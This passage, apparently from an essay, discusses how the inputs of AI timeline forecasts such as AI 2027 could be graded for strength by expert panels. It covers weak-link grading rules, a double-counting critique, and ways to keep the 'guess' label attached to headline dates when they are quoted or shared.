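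Those other people have leanings too. thezvi points out that titotal's blog describes itself as usually about "debunking singularity nerds", meaning people who expect AI to transform the world abruptly. Sympathetic outsiders can have a different blind spot. The forecasters in FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorse the supplement's longer method and used it with their own inputs, getting a median of January 2032, four or five years later than Lifland's and Jurkovic's. They would probably grade some of the inputs harshly but not the method, whereas titotal attacked both. A panel should include both kinds of people.

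Grades can also create a false impression of rigour. Strengths of 0.35 and 0.20 look like measurements, and one person's illustrative scores look the same in a table as the average of 19 experts. Lunt argues that putting a lot of work into guesses signals that readers should take them seriously, and a grading workshop would add more work. There is little evidence on how strong this effect would be. In the experiments on readers, a "high" label seldom raised trust, but those readers saw one word, not a table. Forecasters could reduce the risk by printing words such as "measured", "extrapolated" and "guessed" beside the inputs and putting the scores in an appendix.

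The grades may also do little to help readers choose between forecasts. Four of the five strengths for AI 2027's inputs were between 0.20 and 0.35, and TIMER's scores were similarly bunched. If a forecast takes the grade of its weakest influential input, nearly every AI forecast will get about the same low grade, including Kwa's model, which has far fewer parameters. The grades do separate METR's measured trend, at 0.55, from everything forecasters build on it, and readers lose that distinction when they trust a guess like a measurement.

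The objection about model structure is harder to answer. The critic who ran the tests also accused Lifland and Jurkovic of counting evidence twice. They had cited the recent speedup in METR's trend as a reason to expect a faster-than-exponential curve, and their model separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research. The critic argued that if this assumption explains the faster trend, the trend can't also be evidence for the curve. Lifland regarded the research speedup and the curve as separate processes. Whoever is right, a scorer who rated each input separately could give both inputs credit for the same data.

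Some assumptions have no parameter. The first line of the supplement limits the forecast to a world without large-scale catastrophes, significant disruption to supply chains, or a slowdown imposed by governments or companies. No input represents the chance that these conditions hold, so these assumptions would not receive a grade.

The story has no parameters either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI 2027 relies on narrative technique rather than forecasting. Lifland partly agrees about the effect, and told AXRP that a scenario feels more real to people than an abstract argument. He also recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to one of the story's central details, the goals that the AI systems develop. Grades in a supplement don't help a reader who is absorbed in the story. But AI 2027 had a panel of forecasts beside the text, and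 “10–20%” could have appeared there when the AI systems acquired those goals.

### What a workable scheme would need

Grading by outside experts takes time. Pye's 19 experts spent a full day on nine assumptions. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters by Kwa's count, so at Pye's five to ten minutes each, discussion alone would take about three to five and a half hours. It makes more sense to run a sensitivity analysis first and grade only the inputs that most affect the forecast. A panel of 12 could then do the grading in a day, using 12 working days in total, plus preparation. The project intends to update its forecasts regularly, so the panel would have to return whenever an important input changed. Finding 12 qualified people without a stake in the answer may be harder than finding the time.

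The economist Tyler Cowen saw titotal's findings as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. thezvi replied that titotal's critique was the peer review, and that traditional peer review is "completely broken" in this field. A small standing panel would be faster than a journal and would not depend on a video going viral.

Suppose a headline date takes the grade of the weakest input that can move it by more than a year. With the ranges tried for the automated coder, three inputs qualify, and the weakest, the required horizon, sets the grade at 0.20. If the threshold is two years, only the doubling time qualifies, and the grade rises to 0.35. Forecasters could nearly double their grade by picking the threshold after seeing the results, so they would have to publish the rule and the ranges to try beforehand. They would then sometimes have to print a grade they considered unfair.

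The matrix of Kloprogge and colleagues, which scores assumptions from 0 to 2, covers some of what parameter grades miss. One such assumption is that AI can replace a company's coders once it reaches some finite time horizon. As an illustration, this might score 0 for alternative assumptions, because the AI Futures Project now also forecasts from coding uplift and from revenue, and 1 on each of the other five criteria. The average is 0.83 out of 2, and the assumption greatly determines the result, so it is a weak link. Most of the work is in finding such assumptions. Each of the two Dutch figures contained more than 20, and someone has to go through the whole calculation to list them. Experts may also decline to score an assumption that nobody believes literally, as five of Pye's did with perfect foresight.

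An icon, a colour or a footnote disappears when someone retypes the number. A condition inside the sentence is harder to lose, as in "about 28 months, if a one-year time horizon is enough, which is a guess". A journalist can still cut the condition, but only deliberately. The same words should appear inside the image of any chart, because people share charts without the page around them.

Forecasters would get less attention if they marked their guesses prominently. Lifland told AXRP that the name "AI 2027" contributed to readers focusing on the date more than the team had anticipated, and that the overall response was at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The team wanted a wide audience, and "AI 2027–2047, mostly guesswork" would probably have had a smaller one. A small experiment could show whether a label is worth the lost readers. Researchers could show people the date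 with a footnote, a grade or a condition in the sentence, ask them to pass it on to a friend in one line, and count how many mention that the date is a guess.
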